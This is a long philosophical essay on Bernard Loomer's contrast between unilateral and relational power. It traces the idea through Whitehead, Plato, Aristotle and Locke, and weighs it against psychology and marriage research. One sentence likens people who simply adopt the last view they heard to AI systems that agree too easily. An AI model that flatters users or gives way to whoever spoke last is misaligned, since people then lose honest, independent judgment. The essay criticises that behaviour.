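# Unilateral and Relational Power in Process Thought, and Which Should Guide a Very Capable AI

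## Process thought, Loomer and the origin of the distinction

The American theologian Bernard Loomer (1912–1985) contrasted unilateral and relational power in a 1975 lecture. Unilateral power is the ability to influence other people while being influenced by them as little as possible. Relational power includes the ability to be influenced as well as to influence, and at its fullest it is the ability to sustain a relationship that changes everyone in it. Loomer thought that unilateral power had dominated Western politics, ethics and religion, and that people needed to learn to practise relational power instead.

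The distinction comes from process thought, the philosophy and theology that treats events and their relations, rather than lasting substances, as basic. Its two main figures are Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947), an English mathematician who turned to philosophy, and Charles Hartshorne (1897–2000), an American philosopher who worked as Whitehead's assistant at Harvard. In *Two Conceptions of Power*, Loomer (1976) held that every view of power rests on a view of the self, which in turn rests on a view of what the world is like. So, on his account, an inadequate view of the self leads to an inadequate view of power.

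### Events, prehension and two kinds of relation

In Whitehead's system, the basic realities are momentary events, which he called actual entities, and a lasting thing such as a stone, a tree or a person is a long series of them. Most people instead think of the world as a collection of lasting things, each of which stays itself while various things happen to it.

Each event begins by taking in other events that are already over. Whitehead called this prehension, which means grasping or taking account of something, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Theism*. The event then combines what it has received into one definite experience. It partly determines the result itself, since in process metaphysics no event is wholly produced by others. Once definite, it is finished, and later events can take it in. Whitehead summarized this process as "The many become one, and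 are increased by one."

Hearing a joke roughly illustrates prehension. The last word is funny only because the moment of hearing it still holds the words before it. Whitehead used "feeling" as a synonym for prehension and applied it to everything real, though he did not think everything is conscious. He supposed a scale from very primitive responsiveness to human awareness. A reader who finds that hard to believe can still follow most of Loomer's lecture, because Loomer relies on the idea mainly to describe people.

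On this picture, a person at any given moment starts out as an effect of what others have done, and then decides what to make of it. Loomer made the strong claim that the self is its experiences, rather than something that has them. One consequence is that an event cannot affect the events it came from, because they are over. If Anna's remark upsets Ben, and Ben's answer then makes Anna ashamed, the Anna who feels ashamed is a later stage of the Anna who spoke. Mutual influence is therefore possible only between lives that go on for a while, not between two single moments. Loomer made this point in a note, and added that there is no need to insist on it for ordinary purposes.

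He also relied on an older distinction between internal and external relations. A relation is internal to one of its members if it partly makes that member what it is, so that the member would be different without it. A child's relation to the parents who taught her to talk is internal to her, because with other parents she would have had different habits of speech and perhaps a different mother tongue. A relation is external to a member if it leaves that member's character unchanged. A coin's relation to the pocket it is in is external to the coin, which would be the same coin in any other pocket.

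A relation can be internal to one party and external to the other. A novel, for example, may change a reader's life without affecting its long-dead author. In unilateral power, as Loomer described it, the relation is internal to the person influenced and, at least in theory, external to the person exerting the influence, while in relational power it is internal to both. Loomer still saw a place for external relations. He wrote that partners in a marriage need some space between them, and that a person who lives in and through others is also solitary.

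### Loomer and his lecture

Loomer was a sea captain's son. He took his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1942 with a thesis on Whitehead's method, and became dean of the university's Divinity School in 1945, at the age of 33, according to the Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Bernard M. Loomer (1912–1985)*. (The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deans of the Divinity School* has him starting in 1943, but it also keeps his predecessor in office until 1945, so the later date is more likely.)

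The school was already receptive to this kind of thinking. Axel (1978) recounts in *Process and Religion* that the theologian Henry Nelson Wieman won the faculty over to Whitehead with a lecture in 1926, and that Hartshorne joined the philosophy department two years later. Loomer's thesis was never published but circulated widely, and as dean he brought Whitehead's main book, *Process and Reality*, close to the centre of the curriculum. He published fewer than twenty academic articles. Much of his influence came through students such as John Cobb and Catherine Keller, and through feminist theologians who took up his account of power as an alternative to patriarchal ones. The Whitehead Encyclopedia credits him with the name "process theology", which he later wanted to replace with "process-relational theology" to emphasise relationships.

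Loomer liked to tell a story about asking his father, as a boy, for a bigger baseball glove. His father refused, saying that a glove is meant to give the player a bigger hand for balls that are hard to reach, not to protect him. "Size" became Loomer's word for a person's worth, meaning roughly how much variety and contrast someone can take in without breaking down.

By 1975 Loomer was teaching in Berkeley, California. He gave the lecture on power back in Chicago, in the university's Bond Chapel, on 19 October that year, to inaugurate a lectureship on social ethics. The philosopher C. Robert Mesle (1983) records in *Aesthetic Value and Relational Power* that the Divinity School's quarterly, *Criterion*, published the lecture in the winter of 1976. It appeared again that spring in the journal *Process Studies*.

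The printed text uses both "linear power" and "unilateral power" for the same thing, which can confuse a new reader. The typesetters set part I from Loomer's original draft, which used "linear", and part II from a longer revision, in which he had changed "linear" to "unilateral". "Unilateral" also appears occasionally in part I. Mesle, who built on the lecture, used "unilateral", which is the better word because it points to the one-sidedness that Loomer objected to.

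Loomer took the core of the idea from Hartshorne's account of God. Hartshorne argued that a God who knows and loves the world must be affected by what happens in it, and Loomer considered this the fullest development of relational power anyone had given. He also took from Hartshorne his clearest example of unilateral power, the God of traditional Catholic theology, who acts on the world and receives nothing from it.

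### How active power came to rank above passive power

The idea that power has two sides is much older than process philosophy. Loomer began with one of Webster's dictionary definitions, which describes power as an ability either to produce or to undergo an effect. He noticed that hardly anyone outside science defines power as the ability to undergo something, and he would have preferred the dictionary to join the two abilities with "and" rather than "or".

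The same small word matters in the most famous ancient source, Plato's *Sophist* (1921 translation). A visitor from Elea is arguing with people who believe that only bodies exist. He gets them to admit that justice and wisdom are real although nobody can touch them, and then offers them a mark that bodies and justice might share. He proposes that whatever has any power at all, "either to produce a change in anything of any nature or to be affected", really exists, even if it uses that power only once. The proposal is tentative, and he says that something else may occur to them later.

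The visitor then puts this proposal to the friends of the forms, who believe that true being never changes, and they reject it. They say that acting and undergoing belong only to the world of change. But they agree that the soul knows true being. Plato has the visitor reason that if knowing is something the soul does, then being known is something true being undergoes, and what undergoes something is moved, so true being would not be at rest.

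Process philosophers have cited this passage as a forerunner of their view, but they alter its claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Plato wrote that real things act or are acted upon, whereas process thinkers say that the most concrete real things have the power to do both. Lu, in *Modes of Power and Different Beings in Sophist 246a-249d*, reads Plato's "or" as allowing for things that do both, things that are only acted upon, and things that only act. On this reading, bodies do both, but the forms only act, because a form changes the soul that comes to know it and is not itself changed. If Lu is right, the highest things in Plato's world have something very like unilateral power, and the *Sophist* offers Loomer useful terms more than support for his view. Other scholars read the passage differently, and some confine Plato's proposal to bodies.

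Mesle traced how the active side of power came to rank higher. In his reading, Plato recognizes in the *Sophist* that power has two sides but elsewhere plainly prefers the active one. In the *Republic*, the best things are those least liable to be changed from outside. Even Socrates, who says he loves to learn by talking with others, rarely learns anything from anyone in the dialogues, except in the *Parmenides*, where he is very young.

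Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that the capacity to act and the capacity to be acted on are in one sense a single capacity and in another sense two. Oil burns only if something lights it and the oil itself can catch fire, and he did not say there that either capacity is nobler. In his theology, though, he favors the capacity to act. His God is the Unmoved Mover, which moves other things and is moved by none. Knowing a changing world would require God to change, so this God knows nothing of the world and thinks only of its own thinking. Mesle credits Aristotle for accepting this conclusion.

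Hartshorne accepted the same premise and drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose a bird is singing at noon but might have been asleep. If it had been asleep, a God who knows the bird would have known something different, so something in God depends on the bird. Thomas Aquinas and the classical theists who agreed with him held that God knows the changing world but is in no way affected by it, which Hartshorne thought incoherent. One can avoid the incoherence by denying that God knows the changing world, as Aristotle did, or by accepting that the world affects God.

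Descartes gives Mesle's case weaker support. He defined a substance as a thing that needs no other thing in order to exist, which strictly speaking is true only of God, since everything else needs God's support. Mesle sees in this a preference for affecting over being affected, while granting that it is less explicit than in Aristotle. But a thing that needs nothing else in order to exist could still be influenced by other things. The definition does rule out one created thing being part of what makes another exist, which bears directly on internal relations but only indirectly on power.

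Leibniz saw that if no created thing can be affected by another, then none can act on another either, since nothing could receive the action. He still ranked acting above being acted on, saying that a created thing acts in so far as it is perfect and suffers in so far as it is imperfect. Mesle finds it curious that Leibniz preferred one side of a causal relation that, by his own account, is only apparent.

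John Locke stated the distinction most plainly. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he called fire's power to melt gold an active power and gold's power to be melted a passive one. He suggested, only as something worth considering, that God is above all passive power, that matter may have no active power at all, and that created spirits, which rank between them, may be the only things that have both. Two sections later, he remarked in passing that active power is "the more proper signification of the word power". That remark was about how people use the word, and their usage already ranked active power above passive power.

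Mesle gives both philosophical and practical reasons why this ranking lasted. The philosophical reason is that if a perfect thing already has every good it could have, any change in it must be a loss. The practical reasons are that people want to survive and do so largely by shaping the world to their needs, and that new influences can upset a settled life or community. These practical motives would lead people to prize active power even if no one had ever written about substances. Mesle's survey is therefore good evidence that the ranking runs through much of Western philosophy, but much weaker evidence that soldiers and financiers got it from philosophy.

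Hartshorne rejected the ranking of acting above undergoing. He observed that speaking is a way of acting and listening a way of undergoing, and that people who try to prove their superiority by speaking without listening are poor authorities on what is valuable. He did not rank undergoing higher instead, because both have good and bad forms, and he wanted the good forms of each. Loomer followed him, holding that praising only receptiveness would be as one-sided as praising only control.

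Loomer also warned his audience that neither kind of power exists in a pure state. Both are ideal types, simplified models that real cases match to a greater or lesser degree. Whitehead's metaphysics gives a reason to expect this, since in it every event takes in others, including the events that make up a tyrant's life. Mesle suggested that unilateral power is a special case that arises out of relational power, though he did not work out the argument. If either view is right, the metaphysics alone is not a reason to practise relational power, because everybody is already related to others in the way it describes. People can still choose how open to be, and to guide that choice Loomer needed a view about what is worth having in a human life.

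Loomer granted that, at the most general level, to be actual is to exercise power. But the lectureship was on social ethics, and he focused mostly on people. His examples come from golf, courtship, marriage and labour disputes.

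## Unilateral power: affecting others while staying unaffected

Loomer's full definition of unilateral power covers effects on nature as well as on people, but only intended effects that serve one's own purposes. Someone can influence others without staying uninfluenced by them, and the reverse is also possible. A mother runs her baby's day, but the baby's crying also reshapes hers. A hermit whom nobody can influence has no influence on others either.

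Unilateral power can be direct or indirect, and coercive or persuasive, so the distinction between coercion and persuasion is separate from the one between unilateral and relational power. An advertiser who talks people into buying something exercises unilateral power over them if nothing they think or feel could change what the advertiser wants from them. Someone who acts out of love may also exercise unilateral power, because Loomer's concern is that the other person becomes "a function of one's ends", even if those ends include that person's good.

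"Staying unaffected" has to mean keeping one's purposes unchanged while taking in whatever information serves them. If it meant taking in no information, the definition would apply to no one, since nobody can control a thing they know nothing about. Mesle observed that hunters kill more successfully the more they know about their prey. A deer affects the hunter in that he turns left when it does, but nothing about the deer changes his wish to shoot it. An interrogator who listens closely to a prisoner is in the same position. Loomer did not spell out this meaning, though Mesle came close when he wrote that people have turned learning, which is basically relational, into something unilateral.

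### Worth, rivalry and inequality

Loomer's criticism begins with self-respect. People who think of power as control tend to judge their own worth by how much power they have, and especially by how much pressure they can withstand before they must compromise. Their worth then depends on how they rank against others. His example was a golf club's professional, who may score in the low 70s against the club's members but would be doing well to score in the low 80s in a professional tournament on the same course. Loomer attributed the difference to the rivals. He thought a game of golf is completely friendly only if the players have already accepted a ranking.

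If worth depends on rank, another person's gain feels like one's own loss, and being influenced by others or depending on them starts to feel like weakness. People who want more power try to stay ahead by restricting their rivals' freedom, and they hesitate to commit themselves to anyone they cannot control.

People are naturally unequal in energy, intelligence, ambition and the capacity to love, and being born with more of these wrongs no one. But someone who starts with a little more power can use it to restrict those who have less, and so get further ahead. Loomer thought this was how the rich become richer and the weak more dependent, and why people seldom give up power voluntarily. He pointed out that employers made concessions only once workers had enough power to bring them to the negotiating table, and he said the same of the women's movement.

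He took from the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr the argument that the process has no natural stopping point. People can always imagine more security than they have, and no amount of it ends their anxiety, so their desire for power can become insatiable.

These are all psychological claims, and Loomer supported them mostly with anecdotes. The first is the most important and the easiest to doubt. Loomer himself hedged it, writing that people "too often" base their sense of worth on control. A surgeon, for example, can be proud of her skill and delighted when a colleague acquires it too. The rest of the sequence does not begin where people do not rank themselves against each other.

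### The self-sufficient self

In Loomer's account, this picture of rivalry rests on the view that the self lives in a society but the society is not part of the self. On this view, other people are helpers, companions, obstacles or threats. A person's freedom and abilities come from within, and society only provides occasions to use them, so the ideal is to need nobody. Self-sufficient people can still cooperate and be charitable to the disadvantaged, but the disadvantaged people they most sincerely admire are those who come closest to being self-sufficient themselves.

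Loomer suggested that all this was a fair statement of the Republican Party's official creed. He also found these ideas in one strand of the New Testament, in which Jesus draws his power from God alone and never acknowledges owing any of it to the people around him.

Someone who sees other people mainly as helpers or obstacles will pay attention only to the parts of them that bear on his purposes. An employer hiring a driver wants to know whether she drives safely, and doesn't need to know that she sings well or has a sick father. Loomer called unilateral power "abstract" for this reason. He thought the neglected parts of people eventually have an effect, and he saw the revolts of his own time, by black Americans, American Indians, women and poor countries, as examples.

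Selectivity alone is hardly a fault, because nobody can attend to everything about everyone, and the driver may be glad that her employer leaves her family alone. The complaint is much stronger when one side decides which parts of the other count, as employers did when they treated workers' health as not their concern.

Loomer also claimed that people who keep practising unilateral power become insensitive to the presence of others, whether the other is a person, nature or God. He took Lord Acton's saying that power corrupts to mean that power weakens fellow-feeling and keeps the powerful from seeing how much they depend on everyone else. If he was right, nobody who uses unilateral power stays unaffected. It changes them for the worse, partly by dulling the sensitivity they would need to notice the change.

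### A good settled in advance

In a panel discussion of the lecture, printed as Kopas, Kinast and Bracken's *Power as Persuasion in Process Thought*, the theologian Jane Kopas said that unilateral power at its worst is the tyranny of the ego, and at its best aims at what the person using it perceives as the good of others. The best case is the harder test of Loomer's view, because almost any ethical theory condemns a tyrant.

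Suppose Helen, a retired engineer with money to give away, decides to improve the village her grandparents came from. Education got her own family out of poverty, so she pays for a secondary school without asking anyone in the village. The school opens, and it is a good school. Helen acted on a preconceived good, meaning a good for others that she had settled on before dealing with them.

Helen may just not have known what the villagers wanted. Perhaps the children already went to a decent school across the river but missed six weeks each spring because of floods, and their parents would much rather have had a bridge. She could have learned that from a survey, but a survey would not resolve Loomer's main objection. If she asks the villagers only how to get more children through their exams, their answers help her reach a target she still set alone, much as the deer's movements help the hunter.

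He also thought that people who pursue a preconceived good often wish, perhaps unconsciously, to remake others in their own image. Helen left and prospered, and her school may train children to leave too. The villagers might object to that, or might not have thought about it until somebody raised it.

A survey would also miss what Helen and the villagers might have come to want by working on the problem together. While discussing the floods, they might have thought of a ferry run by the older pupils, with fares that pay for a teacher. The ferry would be an emergent good, because nobody had it in mind beforehand. Helen might also have changed and stopped thinking of departure as success. Instead, she has given the village a school without receiving anything its people would have freely given her.

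Loomer went too far in holding that the true good of people in a relationship is always emergent. If the village well contains arsenic, the villagers should stop drinking from it whether or not they have ever spoken to Helen, and she can know this before she arrives. She cannot so easily know whether they would prefer to filter the water, drill a new well or move. Loomer's argument is convincing about goods that depend on how people want to live, but much less so about goods that nearly everybody needs.

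His own real-life example was the Marshall Plan, under which the United States paid to rebuild western Europe after the Second World War. He found it instructive that some of the nations it helped came to resent the United States. But he gave no evidence about why they did, and a country may resent owing a great deal to a richer one even if the richer one behaves considerately.

Gentleness does not make Helen's project relational either. Kopas warned that people can practise unilateral power under the guise of persuasion when they have already fixed their purpose. If Helen politely holds ten village meetings but would have built the school whatever anyone said at them, her power is still entirely unilateral.

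### Is unilateral power zero-sum?

Mesle went further than Loomer on rivalry, arguing that unilateral power "by definition" increases in one person only as it decreases in another. If I become more able to affect you while staying unaffected by you, you must become less able to do the same to me. On this view, the rivalry comes from the power itself and would exist even among people with no interest in rank.

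Whether that is true by definition depends on how we measure unilateral power. Let *a* be how strongly Anna can affect Ben, and *b* how strongly Ben can affect Anna, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One measure of Anna's unilateral power is the difference, *a* − *b*. Ben's is then *b* − *a*. The two always add up to zero, so Mesle is right on this measure, but only because of how it is defined.

His own wording, the ability to affect while remaining unaffected, fits another measure at least as well. This measure is *a* × (1 − *b*), or Anna's influence multiplied by her insulation from Ben's. Suppose that at first neither can affect the other, so both score 0. If each then gains an influence of 0.5 over the other, both scores rise to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is roughly what happens when two neighbours each buy a loud stereo and become able to keep each other awake.

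The claim that one person can gain only if another loses is partly right on the second measure, but it is not true by definition. It holds when only one side changes. If Anna's influence on Ben grows while his influence on her stays the same, his score falls (unless it was already zero) because he has become less insulated. It also holds at the extreme, where Anna is completely immune to Ben and he therefore has no unilateral power over her.

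Control over nature, which Loomer's definition includes, is another exception. A farmer who learns to prevent potato blight gains power without reducing any other farmer's.

Even when power is zero-sum, its benefits may not be. A father who grabs his daughter as she runs into the road has almost total control over her for a moment, and she gains far more from it than he does. Loomer himself acknowledged that people using unilateral power can benefit each other through bargaining, compromise and the division of labour.

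Loomer said that people *feel* another's gain as their own loss, which is easier to defend than the claim that it always is one. Two golfers can both lower their scores, but they cannot both move ahead of each other. People who care mainly about rank are therefore in a zero-sum contest, and many people do care about rank. But the contest comes from their concern with rank, so he went too far when he said that the sense of loss follows "logically" from defining power as influence.

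### Does holding power reduce attention to others?

Evidence could support or undermine Loomer's claim that power dulls awareness of others. Psychologists have run many experiments on related questions, though they did not design them to test it.

The best-known of these experiments are in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006). In one, 42 undergraduates wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. They then read a story in which they and a colleague have a bad meal at a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague emails the friend, calling the place "marvelous, just marvelous". The reader knows this is sarcastic, but the friend cannot. The students had to say how sincere the message would seem to the friend.

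Students who had written about having power rated its sincerity 3.74 on average, against 4.84 in the other group. They were more inclined to assume that the friend knew what they knew. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large, but with so few students the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.41.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people at about twenty sites. The two groups' average ratings were 3.75 and 3.80, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10 that lies entirely below the original study's interval. The high-power averages in the two studies are almost identical, so the original gap came from the low-power group, about twenty students who gave unusually high ratings.

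In another of the 2006 experiments, people drew a capital E on their foreheads, and researchers recorded whether it would read correctly to an onlooker or only from the drawer's point of view. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated this in person and with online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample showed a difference in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, and its interval of 0.55 to 1.33 is too wide to settle much.

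Many experiments on power also have a design flaw. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 257 (64%) compared people with high power to people with low power without a neutral group. A difference between the two groups could come from either one, but more than half of these studies attributed it to high power.

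Schaerer and colleagues found in their own experiments that people with little power objectified others just as much as people with a lot of it did. They suggest that an unequal relationship makes both sides competitive and concerned with what they can get out of each other. If they are right, Loomer was wrong to blame the habit on the powerful in particular, but their explanation would fit rather well with his claim that unilateral power impoverishes both the strong and the weak.

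Other findings are more favourable to Loomer. Luo and Schnall (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, report five studies in which powerful participants showed less empathy for others' pain, though the size of the effect depended on their personalities. The review *Power and Social Information Processing* cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.29 between having power and judging others negatively. It also describes evidence that powerful people are more likely to see others as useful for their own goals. This fits Loomer's point about selective interest better than the idea that power makes people unable to read others.

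The evidence on that second idea is mixed, as Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues noted in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (2013). A later meta-analysis, *The vertical dimension of social relations and accurate interpersonal perception* (2015), found that people whom experimenters put in a higher position remembered others' words more accurately. They were worse at reading cues in live interactions, but methodological problems put that result in doubt. Among people with dominant personalities, the responsible and empathic ones read others better than average, and the egoistic and aggressive ones read them worse.

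A brief feeling of power also does not reliably make people less helpful. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found no significant overall effect. The results varied with whether others could see the behaviour and with the kind of appeal people received.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), the largest synthesis so far, covers 269,534 people and links power to more attention to rewards, more positive feelings and less inhibited behaviour. Tyler Sabey, who led the work, told the W. P. Carey School of Business for *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) that power is "like caffeine", because it strengthens whatever a person already tends to do. Powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive and sexually harass others. This pattern fits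 the split between responsible and egoistic personalities much better than a general dulling.

This evidence doesn't directly test Loomer's claim, which was about continued practice. Writing about an old memory for a few minutes is a poor substitute for running a company for thirty years. The memory experiments also varied how much control people felt they had over others, not how open those people were to influence in return. The replications are good evidence that a brief reminder of power does little or nothing to perspective-taking. Whether decades of getting one's way have a larger effect is still unknown, and Loomer was more confident about it than his evidence justified.

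### The case for unilateral power

Loomer did not think people should give up unilateral power altogether. He wrote that refusing to use the power one has leads to destruction, and that unilateral power has created reasonably well-ordered societies throughout history. But he objected that such societies neglect or repress much of what people are. He also admitted that when their order is loosened, old roles and values give way and society comes close to chaos. Someone who has to live through that could reasonably prefer to keep the old order.

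Active power is also, as Mesle put it, "how we get things done", and sometimes there is no time for people to influence each other first. A firefighter who orders a family out of a burning house has a preconceived idea of their good, and she should not delay the evacuation to discuss it with them.

A further reason to stay unaffected is to protect other people who would bear the risks of openness. A person may choose to be vulnerable to another, but a president who does so on behalf of a country risks millions of lives, and Mesle granted that national leaders may legitimately feel they have no right to do that. He replied that this would be persuasive only if staying closed and armed carried no risk, and nuclear weapons mean that it does. His reply works for nuclear war, but it is less helpful to a small country whose neighbour has no nuclear weapons and plans to invade.

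A good announced in advance is also easier to check. If Helen promises a school for 200 children by September, anyone can go then and see whether it's there. If she and the villagers agree to see what emerges, nobody can say beforehand what would count as failure, so a careless or dishonest donor could avoid blame.

Constitutions take a similar approach to government. Loomer cited Niebuhr's defence of checks and balances, which assumes that people with power will overreach and limits them from outside, whether or not they become more sensitive. But a check works only by allowing others to affect the person in power. A mayor whom voters can dismiss at the next election does not have purely unilateral power over them, even if she rarely listens to them before then. Accountability therefore supports control that other people can correct, which is already different from affecting others while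 staying unaffected.

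## Why being influenced can count as power

The law opens a mayor to voters' influence by making her stand for election, and she may well see this as a limit on her power. Loomer made the bolder claim that being able to take in an influence is "as truly a mark of power" as being able to exert one. He argued for this claim and denied that it rested on an arbitrary decision about language, though of everything in his lecture it sounds most like a play on words.

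### The argument in four steps

Loomer did not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Absorbing an effect takes strength.
2. "Power" is a term of value. To call people powerless is to rank them lower.
3. The basic measure of people's value is their size, which here means how much of other people's feelings, ideas and freedom they can take in without losing their own identity.
4. So people who receive influence well show power in doing so.

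The first step is true only of some effects. A child who moves to Glasgow picks up the accent without effort. But suppose a grown daughter tells her father that she was afraid of him as a child. It is harder for him to hear her out than to deny it or leave the room, and harder still to let what she says change how he remembers those years.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Loomer thought that people who can accept influence without losing their identity live in a larger world than people who fear it, because their world has room for more complexity and contrast. If the father can take in what his daughter says, his picture of the family grows to include her fear as well as the summer holidays he remembers fondly. On Loomer's account, taking this in also shows that he is secure, since what she says does not threaten his sense of his own worth.

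Loomer called this kind of receptiveness "active openness". A good listener has to pay attention and put aside the reply she was preparing. Her listening also affects the speaker, because people say more to someone who wants to hear it, and they learn something about her from the way she listens. Loomer concluded that speaker and listener both reveal themselves, though seldom equally.

Loomer also accepted that openness has a weakness, which is that people who take in a great deal of influence may lack independence. He warned of a "neurotic dependence on others" that leaves them unfree. For example, someone who cannot buy a coat until three friends approve it is very easily influenced but not powerful. Loomer added that an unlimited urge to dominate people may also come from insecurity.

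Loomer once experienced a mild form of the first problem on a golf course. His partner, a professional's son with an enviable swing, suddenly began to play very well, and Loomer could not keep up. In the middle of a fairway, the partner explained that Loomer had lost his own game by imitating his partner's swing. Loomer told the story to show how inequality can make people lose their sense of who they are, but it is an equally good example of receiving influence badly.

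Loomer wanted people to keep their identity while letting others transform them, and he wrote in a note that receiving influence may enlarge a person's identity. But it is often hard to tell whether someone has lost their identity. Suppose a woman joins a religious community and within a year has changed her opinions, her friends and her name. She says she has grown, but her sister says she has lost her identity. Loomer gave no test for deciding who is right.

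### Soft wax and a good listener

Loomer's short definition of relational power, the ability both to influence and to be influenced, has a related gap. If someone seals a letter by pressing a signet ring into soft wax, the wax takes the ring's design, and the recipient can tell from it whose ring it was. The ring has influenced the wax and the wax has influenced the recipient, so by the short definition the wax has relational power.

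Mesle closed the gap by dividing relational power into three abilities:

1. The ability to be affected, which includes being open, sensitive and empathic.
2. The ability to create oneself out of what one has experienced, by bringing it into some kind of unity.
3. The ability to influence others through the way one has received their influence and responded to it.

He took the pattern from Whitehead's account of an event and offered it as a better statement of what Loomer had meant. That seems fair, because Loomer himself wrote that people decide what to make of the influences they receive.

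The wax lacks the second ability. If someone presses a second ring into it, the second design replaces the first. A person can keep both impressions and work out how they fit together. Suppose Maria's brother tells her over dinner that he is giving up medicine, and the next day their mother tells her that he is throwing his life away. Maria has to make sense of these conflicting accounts, using what she already knows about both of them. She may come to think that her brother is tired of his hospital and not of medicine. When she tells him so, she influences him by offering an interpretation of his own words that he had not thought of.

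Let *s* be the state of a thing before an influence *x* reaches it, and *s′* its state afterwards. For a stone that nothing can mark, *s′* = *s*, for very soft wax, *s′* = *x*, and for Maria, *s′* depends on both *s* and *x*. People who agree with whoever spoke last are much like the wax, as are AI systems that agree too easily.

This also helps with the woman who joined the religious community. Her sister can ask whether the woman's earlier convictions and affections helped form the new ones, or whether the community simply replaced them. That is the right question, though it may be hard to answer.

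Mesle wanted new experience to do more than have some effect on the result. He wanted the new and old experience to support and enrich each other while still contrasting, as the parts of a good piece of music do. A suspicious man who interprets every criticism as envy also combines what he hears with what he already thinks, but he does so by removing the contrast, and he learns nothing.

Mesle applied the same idea to countries. A relationally powerful nation would let the needs and fears of other nations influence its policy without letting them determine it. He cautiously suggested that the Panama Canal treaties might be an example, since the United States seemed to have acted partly because it knew Panamanians felt humiliated by its presence.

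Mesle's repair raises a new problem, because the second ability he describes looks active. Locke classed the mind's ability to receive ideas from outside as a passive power and its ability to compare ideas at will as an active one. If Maria differs from the wax mainly in what she does with what she hears, a critic could say that her power is the familiar active kind and that receiving only supplies its material.

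But she still needed the material. If her brother had not trusted her enough to talk, she would have had only her own guesses to work with. People also differ a good deal in how much they notice when somebody talks to them, which is a difference in their ability to receive influence. The argument therefore supports a slightly weaker claim than "being influenced is power", namely that this ability is an essential part of a larger power. Loomer could have accepted that, since he called it "a necessary component" of relational power.

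### Is this only a new use of the word?

A critic could also complain that Loomer has relabeled a virtue as power. Patience and tact are virtues too, and calling them powers would praise them but add no information about them.

The four steps as they stand do not show that receptivity is power, because power and receptivity could both be valuable without receptivity being a kind of power. The same reasoning would make honesty a power. Loomer also needs to show that receptivity is an ability to undergo effects and that such abilities count as powers.

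The idea that an ability to undergo something can be a power is older than Loomer. Locke called gold's capacity to melt a passive power. But this older usage is too broad, since it also gives a peach the power to bruise. Size is then needed to distinguish the passive powers worth having. The father's ability to hear his daughter makes him a larger person, while the peach gains nothing from being able to bruise. Loomer's argument is stronger when the two claims stay separate, with the older usage showing that receptivity is a power and size showing that it is a good one.

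The second step is then unnecessary. It is also weak, since a hurricane is powerful without being good, and people who call prisoners powerless are often protesting on their behalf. The step is also in tension with the first half of the lecture, where Loomer complained that people judge their worth by their power. He thought that every conception of power brings a measure of worth with it, and he wanted to change the measure. But his case for receptivity does not require people to rank each other by power.

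Calling receptivity a form of power still has a practical purpose. Mesle observed that men often fear seeming weak if they become more sensitive, and that women have often felt they must seek unilateral power to have any effect on their communities. Many parents and teachers also believe that a good adult should appear unmoved by children. If "power" means only control, all these people will see receptivity as giving up power.

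Calling receptivity a form of power can also do harm. A live-in maid may spend all day skillfully absorbing her employer's moods. Telling her that this is power will not raise her wages or let her refuse. Loomer would have said that she has at most a part of relational power, because her employer is not open to her in return. He also did not admire people who let others walk over them, whom he called "spineless doormats". His answer is adequate as long as nobody quotes the claim about receptivity without the rest of the theory.

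### Receiving and resisting

To support his first step, Loomer remarked that the immovable object may be as powerful in its way as the irresistible force. This is an odd example because the force fails to change an immovable object, which makes the object much more like the ideal of unilateral power than like a good listener.

His note to the remark adds to the problem. In it he recalls a New England story, "The Great Stone Face", about a man who from boyhood spends hours looking at a naturally formed face on a mountainside. Over the years his own face comes to resemble it. The man receives the mountain's influence, but the mountain does not change.

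In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished the capacity to be changed, as when oil catches fire, from the capacity to resist change for the worse, as when a firebrick survives a furnace. Loomer blurred this distinction by using "absorb" and "endure" interchangeably.

He can answer that people often need to be steady in order to be open to influence. The father has to keep his temper while his daughter speaks, and he must not be so crushed that she ends up comforting him. Otherwise he would have to stop listening. This is not a contradiction, because he stays firm in one respect so that he can change in another.

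Mesle noticed something similar among his students. Parents and teachers had taught many of them to reject unfamiliar ideas automatically, hoping to keep them stable. Some did stay stable, but many saw their beliefs collapse because they had never practised fitting new ideas with old ones. This is one teacher's impression, and he gave no figures. If he was right, refusing influence can be a poor way to protect one's identity.

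### Husbands who accept influence

Loomer also wrote that letting someone influence us is often the greatest influence we can have on them. The psychologist John Gottman, who spent decades filming couples, said almost the same about husbands. *Men, women aren't that different, says leading marital researcher* (University of Washington, 1999) quotes him as saying that a man "can't be powerful unless he allows himself to be influenced". In his view, competent husbands gain influence by accepting it, while abusive ones rule by fear.

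This makes receptivity a means to active power, so it keeps the old ranking of active power above passive. But it would give even people who care only about getting their way a reason to listen, and it is easier to test than Loomer's claims about size.

Gottman was drawing on a study of 130 newlywed couples. *Predicting Marital Happiness and Stability from Newlywed Interactions* (Gottman, Coan and colleagues, 1998) compared seven models of how couples' behaviour might lead to divorce or a happy marriage. The researchers filmed couples discussing a disagreement and followed them for six years. Husbands' rejection of their wives' influence predicted divorce, as did wives' raising problems in a negative way, but anger did not. The study reported 83% accuracy in predicting which marriages would last and 80% in predicting which couples would be satisfied.

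In the Los Angeles Times article *Study's Advice to Husbands*, Gottman described accepting influence as finding something reasonable in a partner's complaint to agree with. A husband could accept one point and refuse another, which makes him much more like Maria than like the wax. Gottman thought that perhaps a third of men were good at this. He said others feared that if they gave in once they would lose everything, which is close to the fear of influence that Loomer described.

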